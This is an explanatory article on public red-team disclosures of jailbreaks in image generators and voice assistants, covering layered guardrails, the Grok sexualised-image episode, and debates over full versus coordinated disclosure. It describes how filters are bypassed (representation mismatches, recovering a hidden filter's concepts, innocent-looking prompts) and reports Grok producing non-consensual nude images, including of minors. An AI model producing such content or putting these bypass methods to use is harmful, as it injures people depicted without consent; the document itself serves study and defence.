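# Public red-team disclosures of jailbreaks in image generators and voice assistants

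## How image and voice guardrails work, and what a public red-team disclosure is

An image generator is an AI system that makes or alters pictures on request, and a voice assistant is one that holds a spoken conversation. The companies that run them prohibit some outputs, including sexual images of children, sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII), help with weapons, and speech that imitates a real person's voice. They enforce these rules with guardrails, which are measures inside or around the model that keep a system from producing prohibited content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to produce content its guardrails are meant to block. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and report its weaknesses. Developers red-team their own systems before release. Outsiders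 do it too, and their published findings are called public red-team disclosures.

People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, a guardrail failure that most users never encounter can still happen many times a day.

### One request through an image generator

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document dated 8 September, sets out the route that a request takes. (Images 2.6 followed in November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it.)

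Before a request reaches the image model, a language model checks the prompt against OpenAI's policies, and the system refuses the request if it fails. OpenAI's earlier *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) described this layer as a set of classifiers, models trained to sort inputs into permitted and forbidden, so the company seems to have changed the design within five months. If the request passes, what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model examines the text and any photograph the user has uploaded for editing. It has to consider the two together because an ordinary portrait and an ordinary-sounding instruction can combine to produce NCII.

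Some systems also rewrite the request. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) studied DALL·E 3, which OpenAI retired in May 2026, and described a language model placed between the user and the image model. It mainly expanded short requests into fuller descriptions to produce better pictures, but it also toned down harmful requests and refused some outright. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Images*, still includes an optional field for a revised prompt, though OpenAI does not list rewriting among the safety layers of Images 2.5.

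The image model's own training is another guardrail. OpenAI filters its training data, including for sexual content that involves minors. It also trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons about a request before it draws, to turn a violating request into an acceptable picture. OpenAI tested this mode and the ordinary "instant" mode with prompts it wrote to provoke violations. Before any blocking, 22.0% of the images from instant mode broke policy, compared with 6.7% of those from thinking mode.

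After an image is generated, the safety reasoning model checks it and withholds it if it breaks policy. In the April card, OpenAI reported how much each layer contributed. A grader model (usually called a judge) classified each image as violating or not, by consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI then counted how many of the violating images the prompt layer and the image layer would each have stopped.

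| Images 2.0, prompts written to provoke violations | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The two modes have similar rates of images that are both violating and unblocked, at 0.9% and 0.8% of all generated images. Thinking mode produces far fewer violations, but the later layers miss a larger share of them. A plausible reading is that the requests that get past the model's training are also harder for the filters to catch.

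Account enforcement comes last, after the conversation ends. OpenAI combines automated and human review, and suspends some accounts where it detects a continuing pattern of misuse. It describes this procedure in detail only for biological misuse. For sexual or violent images, OpenAI says in the cards only that monitoring and enforcement exist.

OpenAI leaves much undisclosed. Its September card dropped the breakdown by layer and gave only end results, without the number of prompts tested. Violating images got through on 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts for the two Images 2.5 models and on 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the differences were not statistically significant. The April figure for Images 2.0 was roughly half the September one, presumably because OpenAI had changed the test, though outsiders cannot check this. Neither card includes the thresholds at which the filters act or the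 rate at which they refuse legitimate requests. Villa and colleagues made the same complaint about the DALL·E models, whose filter design they had to infer from outside because OpenAI had not documented it publicly.

### The same journey in sound

Voice assistants come in two designs, which call for different guardrails. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* describes the older design as the traditional one. In it, one model transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes an answer and a third model reads the answer aloud. Developers using this design can reuse a text assistant's guardrails, checking the transcript before it reaches the text model and the written reply before it is read aloud. But a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, accent and apparent age, so a child and an adult who say the same words produce the same text.

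A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio directly, without a separate transcription step. OpenAI's current voice models work this way. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) describes models that listen and speak at the same time. An image system can hold back a finished picture until a check is complete, but a voice system may already be halfway through a sentence. OpenAI therefore checks both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation. When a check flags something, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Harder questions go to one of OpenAI's text models, whose safety training then governs the answer. OpenAI applies monitoring and account enforcement afterwards, as it does for text.

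OpenAI does not state whether the live checks work on the sound itself, on a transcript or on both, which makes it harder to work out what they could miss. It also does not report how often they interrupt harmless conversations. Its red-teamers, some of them external, tested for impersonation, speaker identification, scams and distorted audio with the system-level protections switched off, so their results concern the model's training. The card describes these results without giving numbers.

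Voice systems also need a limit on whose voice they can produce. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from 2024, treated unauthorised voice generation as a separate risk from prohibited content. A request for money can be harmless as text but deceptive in an imitation of the listener's daughter's voice, and a check on the words alone would not catch it. OpenAI limits ChatGPT's voice mode to nine predefined voices and has safeguards against mimicking real people, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. A voice-cloning service cannot restrict voices this way because its customers pay to copy them, so it has to ask whether the owner of the voice agreed.

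### Why several layers still let things through

A prompt check examines words, the image model works from a numerical encoding of those words, and the output check examines pixels. Villa and colleagues found that in DALL·E 3 the language model that handled the request and the encoder that fed the image model interpreted text differently, so a request could look acceptable at one stage and mean something else at the next. Some facts that determine whether an image is abusive appear in none of these representations. For example, an output filter can detect nudity, but it cannot determine from the pixels whether the person shown agreed to the picture or, in many cases, whether that person exists.

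Adding layers helps, and OpenAI's April figures allow a rough check of how much. If the prompt and image layers in instant mode made mistakes independently, about 2.9% of violating images would get past both, compared with the actual 3.9%. In thinking mode, the expected figure is 12.0% and the actual figure is 12.5%. The mistakes therefore overlap only a little more than they would by chance, which is a respectable result for the design. This result applies to a fixed list of prompts, though. Someone who keeps trying and reuses whatever works is searching for requests that get past both layers.

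The other source of failure is the choice of blocking threshold. A filter typically produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the system blocks. Recall is the share of real violations that a judge or filter flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real violations. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so the system refuses more legitimate requests. The 96.1% in the table is a recall figure, and OpenAI publishes no corresponding precision figure.

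Google lets its business customers make part of this choice. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, the documentation for the Imagen image models, lists three levels of filtering, with the middle one as the default, and warns that the loosest "might increase objectionable content". A separate setting controls whether Imagen may depict no people, only adults (including celebrities) or people of any age. For Google's Gemini text models, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* distinguishes the probability that content is harmful from the severity of the harm. Content can score low on one and high on the other, so a developer who blocks on probability alone will let through some content with a low probability of harm but high severity. On recent Gemini models these adjustable filters are off by default, while fixed filters against child sexual abuse material stay on.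 OpenAI also lets developers who build on its image models choose between standard and less restrictive filtering.

*RISE*, a paper from the security firm White Circle (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the threshold matters. The researchers ran automated red-teaming tools against an image model on their own machines and changed only the strictness of the filter on its output. The most successful tool got prohibited images from 13.0% of attempts under the permissive setting and from none under the strict one. But strict filters can also block acceptable requests. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the image service kept rejecting requests that ChatGPT accepted, even with the less restrictive setting. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but model developers hear such complaints from paying customers,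 so they face pressure to loosen their filters as well as to tighten them.

Readers of a disclosure cannot tell from a model's name alone which guardrails were in place. The same model can behave differently in a consumer app than in a developer's product, and its behavior can change again when a customer adjusts one setting.

### When there is nothing to bypass: Grok in January 2026

All of this assumes that a guardrail exists. The largest recent scandal over AI images was mostly about a missing guardrail, or at least one that did not operate.

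Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to undress the person. *Elon Musk AI's Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far* (Olson, 2026) describes a woman who posted a picture of herself on New Year's Eve and found nude versions of it circulating within hours. Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* reports that the targets included people Grok itself had identified as underage.

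The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of an estimated 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. That total includes images of men and children. The CCDH's figure for women alone was just under 2 million, which is closer to the Times estimate.

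Neither number is a count of NCII. The CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included underwear and swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* includes the group's caution that it had not examined the original photographs or prompts, or determined consent. Some of the people pictured had requested the images themselves. KEYT, an American broadcaster, cites the detection firm Copyleaks, which thought the trend may have begun with adult performers promoting themselves. The CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children needs even more care because the scaling factor implies that it rests on about 100 images in the sample, though even a fraction of that total would be appalling. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that 29%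 of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

Evidence of what users typed suggests that most of the images did not come from jailbreaks. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 50,000 requests to Grok from the days around the new year and found them full of everyday words about clothing, KEYT reports. Grok complied with these plain requests, so users did not need jailbreaks, though there may well have been some among the millions of requests. Musk suggested that jailbreaking might explain some of the images. Responding on 14 January to reports of naked images of minors, he wrote that Grok refuses illegal requests and that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" sometimes has unexpected results, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it*.

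A finding is a jailbreak if the system normally refuses the plain request but some special input gets the content out anyway. If the plain request works, the guardrail is missing, even if the terms of service prohibit the content. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X, which did have rules, first responded by blaming users and threatening to suspend them. That amounts to relying on account enforcement, with little to block requests beforehand. X later limited the feature to paying users (on 9 January) and added technical restrictions on undressing people (on 14 January). By then, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations.

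Jailbreaks and missing guardrails call for different remedies, and for different handling by whoever finds them. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by fixing a specific flaw, but a missing guardrail requires a decision to build one or withdraw the feature. When a guardrail is missing, keeping the input secret protects nobody, because any user can think of it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and remove its guardrails, so people learn little from a disclosure that those guardrails fail.

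### Who publishes, and what they publish

Disclosures come from several kinds of people with different aims. Academics such as Villa and colleagues, who work at New York University and its Abu Dhabi campus, publish at security conferences and usually want to establish how a class of system fails. Security firms such as White Circle and Mindgard, which published its own reports in 2026, do similar research but also sell testing or protection, so a striking result helps advertise their services. Campaign groups like the CCDH tend to document harm that has already reached the public, and they write for regulators and newspapers. Journalists run their own tests and counts, as the Times did with Grok. Employees make disclosures least often but are potentially the best informed, since they may know about internal test results and warnings that outsiders can't see.

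Not all testers have the developer's permission. Some report through a bug bounty, a programme in which a developer pays outsiders to report weaknesses within a stated scope. Others test without an invitation and depend on a safe harbour, if one exists. A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith testers from account bans, lawsuits or prosecution.

A typical disclosure names the system, the date and the kind of prohibited content. Research papers usually also report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produced prohibited content, and define what counts as an attempt and a success. A disclosure may also show a few outputs with the worst parts masked, describe any contact with the developer and propose remedies. People disagree about whether to publish attack examples, which are concrete inputs that bypass a guardrail or code that produces such inputs.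 Authors can release some materials and withhold closely related ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues coordinated with the affected companies before publication and promised to release their software, their test environment and their criteria for judging nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They withheld the criteria for hate and suicide, the strategies their system had discovered, the final prompts and the unsafe images.

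People disagree about how much a red-team disclosure should reveal. Advocates of full disclosure would publish a weakness in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, because they think a claim nobody can check is worth little and that developers fix flaws that embarrass them. Advocates of coordinated disclosure would report the weakness to the developer first and publish after a fix or a set period, and many of them would still leave out the working details. Others would keep attack examples private permanently, or share them only with people who have a reason to hold them, because the victims of a fake nude or a cloned voice are bystanders who can't protect themselves by installing a patch. The dispute is partly about values, chiefly how much risk to third parties is acceptable for the sake of public scrutiny. It is also about whether the published failures are real, whether developers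 fix them, and whether the people who make abusive images and recordings learn anything new from researchers.

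## The case for publishing attack examples in full

The full-disclosure view comes from software security. In October 2001 Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, published an essay calling the open publication of software flaws "information anarchy". He wanted researchers to keep the details to themselves. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, answered him in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) and restated his position in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"*, which CSO Online published in January 2007.

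In the later essay, Schneier writes that researchers at first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored the reports or threatened to sue if the researchers went public. Researchers then tried announcing that a flaw existed without giving details. Companies called such flaws "theoretical" until a hacker exploited one, and then rushed out a patch and blamed the hacker. They started fixing flaws routinely only after researchers published complete details. Schneier gives no figures, so this is one participant's account, but he also offers an economic explanation. A flaw hurts the people who use a product much more than the company that sells it, so the company treats it as a public relations problem, and outsiders who want a fix have to make that problem worse.

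Schneier, a leading advocate of full disclosure, concedes that attackers learn about a published flaw at the same time as everyone else, though he thinks the benefits usually far outweigh this. In 2006, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *"Faux" Disclosure*, objected to an earlier version of his claim, saying that companies respond to the threat of disclosure. Schneier's 2007 essay accepts much of this objection and endorses giving a company a head start before publication, but only while publication remains a real threat.

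Researchers who publish AI jailbreaks in full draw on four separate arguments from this tradition. Some apply better than others to image and voice systems.

### Secrecy protects the developer's reputation more than its users

Supporters of full publication argue that secrecy does more for the developer's reputation than for anyone's safety. In their view, withholding examples keeps little from determined attackers, who can find a guardrail's weaknesses without help, but it stops customers and the public, who mostly can't, from seeing how weak the guardrail is.

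The premise about attackers is plausible for image generators, where an attack may take no technical skill. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports that prompts requiring little effort got restricted pictures out of several leading systems.

The best-known case supporting the premise about users is Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) examined its built-in filter in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The filter converted each finished picture into a list of numbers and compared it with 17 stored lists, each representing a forbidden concept. If the picture's list was too close to any of these, the user got a black image. The code was public, but the developers had published the concepts only as numbers, without naming them.

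The researchers recovered 15 of the filter's 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual. The filter had no concept for violence or gore, so it let through violent pictures of children. It also blocked harmless images. It stopped 8 of 15 attempts to generate a picture of Donald Trump in swimwear, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden. A business building a product on Stable Diffusion could not have learned from the documentation that it needed its own violence filter.

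Rando and colleagues concluded that "security by obscurity is rarely warranted." They asked developers to document their guardrails, keep a public list of known failures and name a contact for people reporting new ones. They shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team, who said they had hidden the concepts to spare users explicit material. The researchers thought this reason was valid but outweighed by the harms of secrecy. They later learned that a plain list of the concepts had been in an online repository that the project did not link to, which looks more like disorganisation than a cover-up. The case therefore supports the claim that secrecy hurts honest users, but provides little evidence about whether developers keep secrets to protect their reputations.

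A developer could document what its filter covers without anyone publishing inputs that beat it. Publishing working examples, as Rando and colleagues did, therefore requires a justification beyond the value of documentation.

### Claims that nobody can reproduce cannot be checked

One scientific argument for publishing attack examples in full is that readers need the inputs and outputs to interpret an attack success rate. The rate depends on which requests the researchers chose, how many attempts they allowed and how they judged the results. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone how much each of these choices affected it, so if researchers withhold the examples, readers have to trust their judgment.

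In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained that many papers on jailbreaking withheld their prompts or code, or relied on commercial models that kept changing. They responded with a public repository of attacks on text chatbots, which includes the prompts, the model's responses, the judge's verdicts and the settings for each attack. The accompanying test set has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics.

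When the project's researchers reran one well-known attack, it succeeded slightly less often than earlier papers had reported, mainly, they thought, because the requests were harder and the judge stricter. They also compared six automated judges with the majority verdict of three human experts. Agreement ranged from 56.0% to 90.7%, and the worst judge wrongly counted 64.2% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Without the original responses, outsiders can't rescore the results with a better judge. White Circle's partial release limits outside checking in the same way.

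Chao and colleagues knew that other researchers had hesitated to release such material. They gave the results to leading AI companies before publication and offered three reasons for releasing them:

- The code for most attacks was already public, so "malicious users already possess the means to produce adversarial prompts".
- Most of the information that the test requests sought was available through search engines.
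- Developers could train models on the examples to make them more resistant.

The second reason doesn't carry over well to images and voices. A chatbot that repeats something from a search engine may add little to the dangerous information already available. But a fake nude of a particular woman, or a recording in her cloned voice, is harmful in itself and doesn't exist until somebody makes it. This also limits how much researchers can release for checking, since nobody can responsibly publish a sexual image of a real person to let others confirm that a jailbreak worked.

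Independent checking doesn't require publishing the examples, because a reviewer or a rival laboratory could see them under an agreement. Advocates of full disclosure can reply that such agreements let somebody, often the developer, choose the checkers.

### Defenders need shared examples

The third argument is that publishing attacks in full helps the people who build guardrails. They need examples of attacks to train filters, and they can compare filters fairly only by running the same tests on each. A small team is unlikely to find enough varied examples by itself. If these premises hold, a shared public collection should lead to better filters and fairer comparisons.

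Adversarial Nibbler was a public competition meant to build such a stock for image generators by finding prompts that look innocent but produce harmful pictures (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, *Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). In the first round, from July to October 2023, participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from five models (DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion). They didn't know which model had made which picture. They selected a harmful one and described what was wrong with it.

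The organisers recruited mainly among academics. Altogether 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. Website statistics suggest that 57.5% of participants were in North America and almost none in Africa. One enthusiast tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied 566 of the submissions, over a third of the total, so the collection is less of a crowd's work than the headcount implies. (The organisers sampled down this person's entries in their analysis.)

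The round produced over 10,000 pairs of prompts and images with automated safety labels. The organisers also hired 14 trained safety raters to label the 1,518 pairs that participants formally submitted, with five raters examining each pair. The raters largely agreed with participants about sexual images but hardly at all about stereotypes. Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 images, while at least three of the five raters saw them in only three images. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype. Anyone using these labels to train a filter has to decide whose judgements to use.

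The organisers then compared the human labels with an ensemble of proprietary filters. The text filters caught only 227 of the 731 prompts that humans considered unsafe, a recall of 31%. The unsafe prompts they missed made up 32.8% of all submitted prompts. The image filters did much better, missing harmful images in 9.9% of the pairs, a recall of about 86%. The set was deliberately difficult, because participants submitted prompts that had already worked. The labelling rule was also strict, since anything counted as unsafe unless at least three raters called it safe.

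Google released the data under a licence that allows anyone to modify and repost it, according to *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which reused the data to study how people differ in judging images. But the organisers did not report results for individual models, partly to "avoid advertising cracks in certain models" and partly because the commercial services could change during the competition.

After four rounds the collection had grown to 6,105 prompts, 3,748 of them unique. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 of these as seeds and had language models produce 27,650 more, which covered far more places and worked about as often as the originals. A public dataset that can be expanded this way is useful to anyone testing a filter, and would be equally useful to someone trying to evade one.

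Public examples have also made defences easier to compare. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) ran a shared set of prompts through different filters on the same image model, and the average share that still produced risky pictures ranged from zero to 67% across filters. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used one published attack to test five defences. On one image generator, an automated detector found nudity in 84.7% of outputs with no defence and in 31.9% to 80.1% with one. The researchers' own defence did best, but the runner-up on that generator came last on a second one, which a developer testing only its own product with its own examples would have missed.

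Researchers have also reused public prompts to test voice models. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) converted requests from JailbreakBench to speech and tested ten audio models and two defences. Other teams train on public sets. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 1,400 training prompts from I2P, an open collection of prompts for inappropriate images. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built training data for text models from HarmBench, another public set.

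Before-and-after figures are the best test of whether such training works. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected attacks on models that accept audio, trained an open-weight model on about 10,000 examples to act as a guard, and released the data and the guard. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports a similar exercise with a guard for text.

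| Guard | Attacks in the test | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, Yang and colleagues | Kind used in training, harmful answers | 87.0% | 14.1% |
| Audio, Yang and colleagues | First kind absent from training | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Audio, Yang and colleagues | Second kind absent from training | 33.0% | 3.0% |
| Text, *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* | Kinds used in training, new content | 69.4% | 0.7–1.4% |

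The audio guard also raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings. These are large improvements, but the audio results call for some caution. Yang and colleagues ran the tests themselves, and their headline totals disagree. The guard's overall rate is about 20% in the summary and 11.32% in the results, while weighting the component rates by the number of test items gives 9.0%. In about 70% of the items, an attack counted as a success if the model failed to recognise a harmful recording, which is a less serious failure than producing prohibited content. The first row of the table excludes those items.

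The evidence is thinner for image filters. *AEIOU* (2024) reports that adding just 25 successful attack prompts, heavily weighted, to a filter's training data reduced the success rate of one type of attack to 7%.

This is good evidence that attack examples help defenders, but much weaker evidence for publishing them, because the audio guard and AEIOU teams trained on attacks they had produced themselves. A developer who received the same examples privately could have trained the same guard. Publication specifically helps defenders whom the discoverer doesn't know or wouldn't think to contact, such as a small company building on an open-weight model. That benefit is real, judging by how often researchers reuse the public sets, but none of these studies measured it.

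### Publicity makes developers act

The last argument is Schneier's economic one. Developers fix the failures that hurt their business, and a working example that any journalist can try hurts it more than a vague warning, so publication should lead to quicker fixes. The premise about incentives may be even stronger for image generators than for ordinary software, because a dissatisfied software customer can switch to a competitor, whereas a person who appears in a fake nude may never have been a customer.

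JailbreakBench reports that the most popular jailbreak from a public website worked on 90% of test requests with Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, but on none with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched it because it was popular. But it also failed completely on Meta's Llama 2, which was so cautious that it refused more than 60% of harmless requests. A model can evidently resist a well-known jailbreak for other reasons, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI patched this one.

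### Patches close flaws, but filters have to generalise

The main objection to publishing attacks in full is that guardrails can't be patched the way software can. A software patch normally removes a particular defect, and the published attack stops working on every copy that installs it. A filter that has learned from examples has no single defect to remove. More training changes which inputs it blocks, but an attacker can look for others that get through. If filters learn only the examples they have seen, publication helps attackers and lets defenders make only a temporary fix.

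In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, two simple defences that required no training stopped every attack of the kinds used to train the guard but missed about 23% of attacks from kinds the researchers had held back. One defence also flagged 54.8% of a set of harmless texts. Attackers can adapt to a specific defence too, although in *PromptSafe* (2025) an attacker who knew how an image defence worked raised the share of unsafe pictures only from 6.25% to 9.13%. Publication has not eliminated the failures that Adversarial Nibbler collected in 2023. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), researchers were still building tools to find innocent-looking prompts with harmful results.

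Advocates can point to the two middle rows of the table, where an audio guard resisted kinds of attack absent from its training. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that training a text guard on a few examples substantially reduced both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. So filters generalise to some extent. But the unfamiliar attacks on the audio guard were fairly weak, succeeding on 23% and 33% of attempts before training, and had not been designed to beat this guard. Chao and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own tests, where reusing attacks made against an undefended model shows only the minimum that a tailored attack could achieve.

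The objection therefore weakens the claim that published examples will fix filters more than the claim that they help to compare filters. Researchers could measure the 23% figure only because they had several kinds of attack and could hold some back. But once a test set is public, a developer can train on it and score well without making the filter much safer, so an honest comparison also needs examples that the developer has not seen.

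## The case for telling the developer first and publishing with details withheld

A developer needs the working input to reproduce a failure and build a fix. Customers, regulators and people who might appear in a fake nude need to know which system fails, how and how often, which they can learn without seeing the input. Supporters of coordinated disclosure therefore want researchers to give the developer everything and the public a summary. They think this keeps most of the benefit of full disclosure without giving would-be abusers an input to copy.

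Software security has long used a similar compromise. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for flaw reports, normally publishes 45 days after a report, and Google's Project Zero team gives developers 90 days. The technical details usually come out eventually, because by then users can install a patch. Researchers who disclose jailbreaks, however, often withhold the working input even after a fix, because a retrained filter may still miss variations of it.

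Withholding details gives up the outside checking and shared examples that full disclosure provides. The approach also depends on the developer reading the report and acting on it.

### Recording the failure

Before anyone contacts a company, the first step is to write a record that a stranger could use to reproduce the failure. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard form for this record in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted AI to have the kind of reporting system that software security developed over decades. They define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that let a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety or security, so the form can be used to report a nude picture of a real person as well as a data leak.

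The reporter enters the system and its version, a session identifier, the time of the failure, a description and the policy the system violated. The form also has fields for how severe and common the flaw is and whom it affects. For a flaw that shows up as a tendency over many attempts, the reporter adds examples, the material needed to repeat the test and a statistical argument that the evidence is sufficient.

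Some of these fields are especially important for image generators. The same prompt can be refused on one attempt and produce a prohibited picture on the next, so a report has to include the number of attempts. Kharlapenko and colleagues, the White Circle team, requested three pictures for every prompt. They also marked the tests run with OpenAI's more permissive filter setting, since a developer who tries to reproduce a failure under the wrong setting may conclude that it doesn't exist. If the session identifier lets the developer find an exchange that produced an abusive picture in its own logs, the finder may not need to send a copy of the image.

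### Working out who else has the problem

An attack on one company's system may work on a competitor's. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (July 2026) reported that a jailbreak the security firm Mindgard had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. Anyone who tells only the first developer before publishing leaves the competitor to learn about its weakness from the news.

Other attacks don't carry over to different models. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts that another team had developed against an older image model on newer ones. About 0.8% succeeded on DALL·E 3, according to an automated judge, and none on GPT-Image-2. A finder can't assume that an attack will or won't carry over, and has to choose between testing more systems, which may mean making more prohibited pictures, and warning other developers about an attack that might not affect them.

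One product may also combine parts from several companies, so researchers may need to notify more than one developer. *From Explicit-to-Implicit* (2026), a study of attacks on image filters, reports that before submitting the paper, its researchers notified the developers of the image models and safety filters they had tested. The models included Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image, and the filters were Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation service. Notifying the developer of an open-weight model can have only a limited effect, because the developer can improve the next version but can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

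Longpre and colleagues proposed shared infrastructure for reporting flaws, including a coordination centre that would receive a report once and send it to every developer concerned. This would save finders much of the work. But the centre would hold many working attacks, so it would need good security and a defensible rule about which companies may receive them. A rule that admits only large developers would exclude the small companies that advocates of full disclosure worry about.

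### Finding a channel that accepts the report

Developers have well-established channels for reporting security flaws, such as a bug that exposes another customer's data, but a request that produces a prohibited picture often doesn't qualify. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and other model safety problems because, it said, they are rarely separate bugs that it can fix directly. It pointed people who found them to a feedback form. The bounty Google launched for its AI products in October 2025 similarly paid for security flaws and abuse of the products' capabilities, but Google asked people to report jailbreaks and harmful content through the feedback tools in each product. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot, its AI assistant, also concentrates on security flaws, and xAI has taken security reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others.

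Anthropic has paid for some content bypasses. In August 2024 it began inviting testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests, and it later raised the top reward from $15,000 to $25,000. These programmes focused on severe dangers such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological questions in 2025. Both companies found a way to pay for jailbreaks when they considered the harm serious enough, which weakens the argument that bounties can't handle them. None of these programmes was meant for sexual images of real people.

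An early case involved a related weakness in how ChatGPT handled users' photographs. The researcher Demeng Chen found a way past OpenAI's policy restrictions that made ChatGPT generate text about the subjects of a picture. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security firm Trend Micro, buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to the companies concerned. On 13 December 2023, it published advisory ZDI-23-1772, *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability*.

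OpenAI replied on 5 December that its bug bounty did not cover this type of flaw and that it would pass the report to the appropriate team. The next day, the Zero Day Initiative told OpenAI that it would publish its advisory, and it did so a week later. The advisory gives two dates for the original report, 21 November and 5 December, so OpenAI had either 22 or eight days' notice. The advisory describes the weakness in general terms and leaves out the input. It lists no fix, and its only advice to users is to restrict their interaction with ChatGPT.

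OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bounty, and it became public anyway. A bounty gives the finder a reason to wait, usually money and recognition, so by declining the report OpenAI gave up that influence over the timing. The public learned of the problem without learning how to exploit it, but got no evidence that anyone had fixed it.

The advisory also shows how badly the categories used to score software flaws fit this kind of failure. The Zero Day Initiative rated the severity at 6.5 out of 10, using a standard formula that considers damage to confidentiality, data integrity and system availability. It scored the effect on confidentiality as high and the other two as nil. A fake nude of a stranger may expose no stored data, corrupt no files and take no service offline, so it would score low, and a bounty team that sorts reports by such scores would rank it near the bottom.

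### Agreeing a date

A publication date is supposed to give the developer time to act while keeping up the pressure. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the firm discovered another ChatGPT weakness on 1 January, reported it on 28 January and published on 19 February. The weakness let users make sexualised images of both invented and real people. OpenAI had 22 days before publication, about a quarter of what Project Zero allows and five days fewer than Mindgard had taken to report the weakness.

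A shorter period makes some sense here because the developer of a hosted image generator can change a filter for all its users at once, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install a patch. Delay also gives people more time to make abusive images of someone who doesn't know the weakness exists. But retraining a model takes longer than adjusting a filter, and a developer in a hurry may block the reported wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

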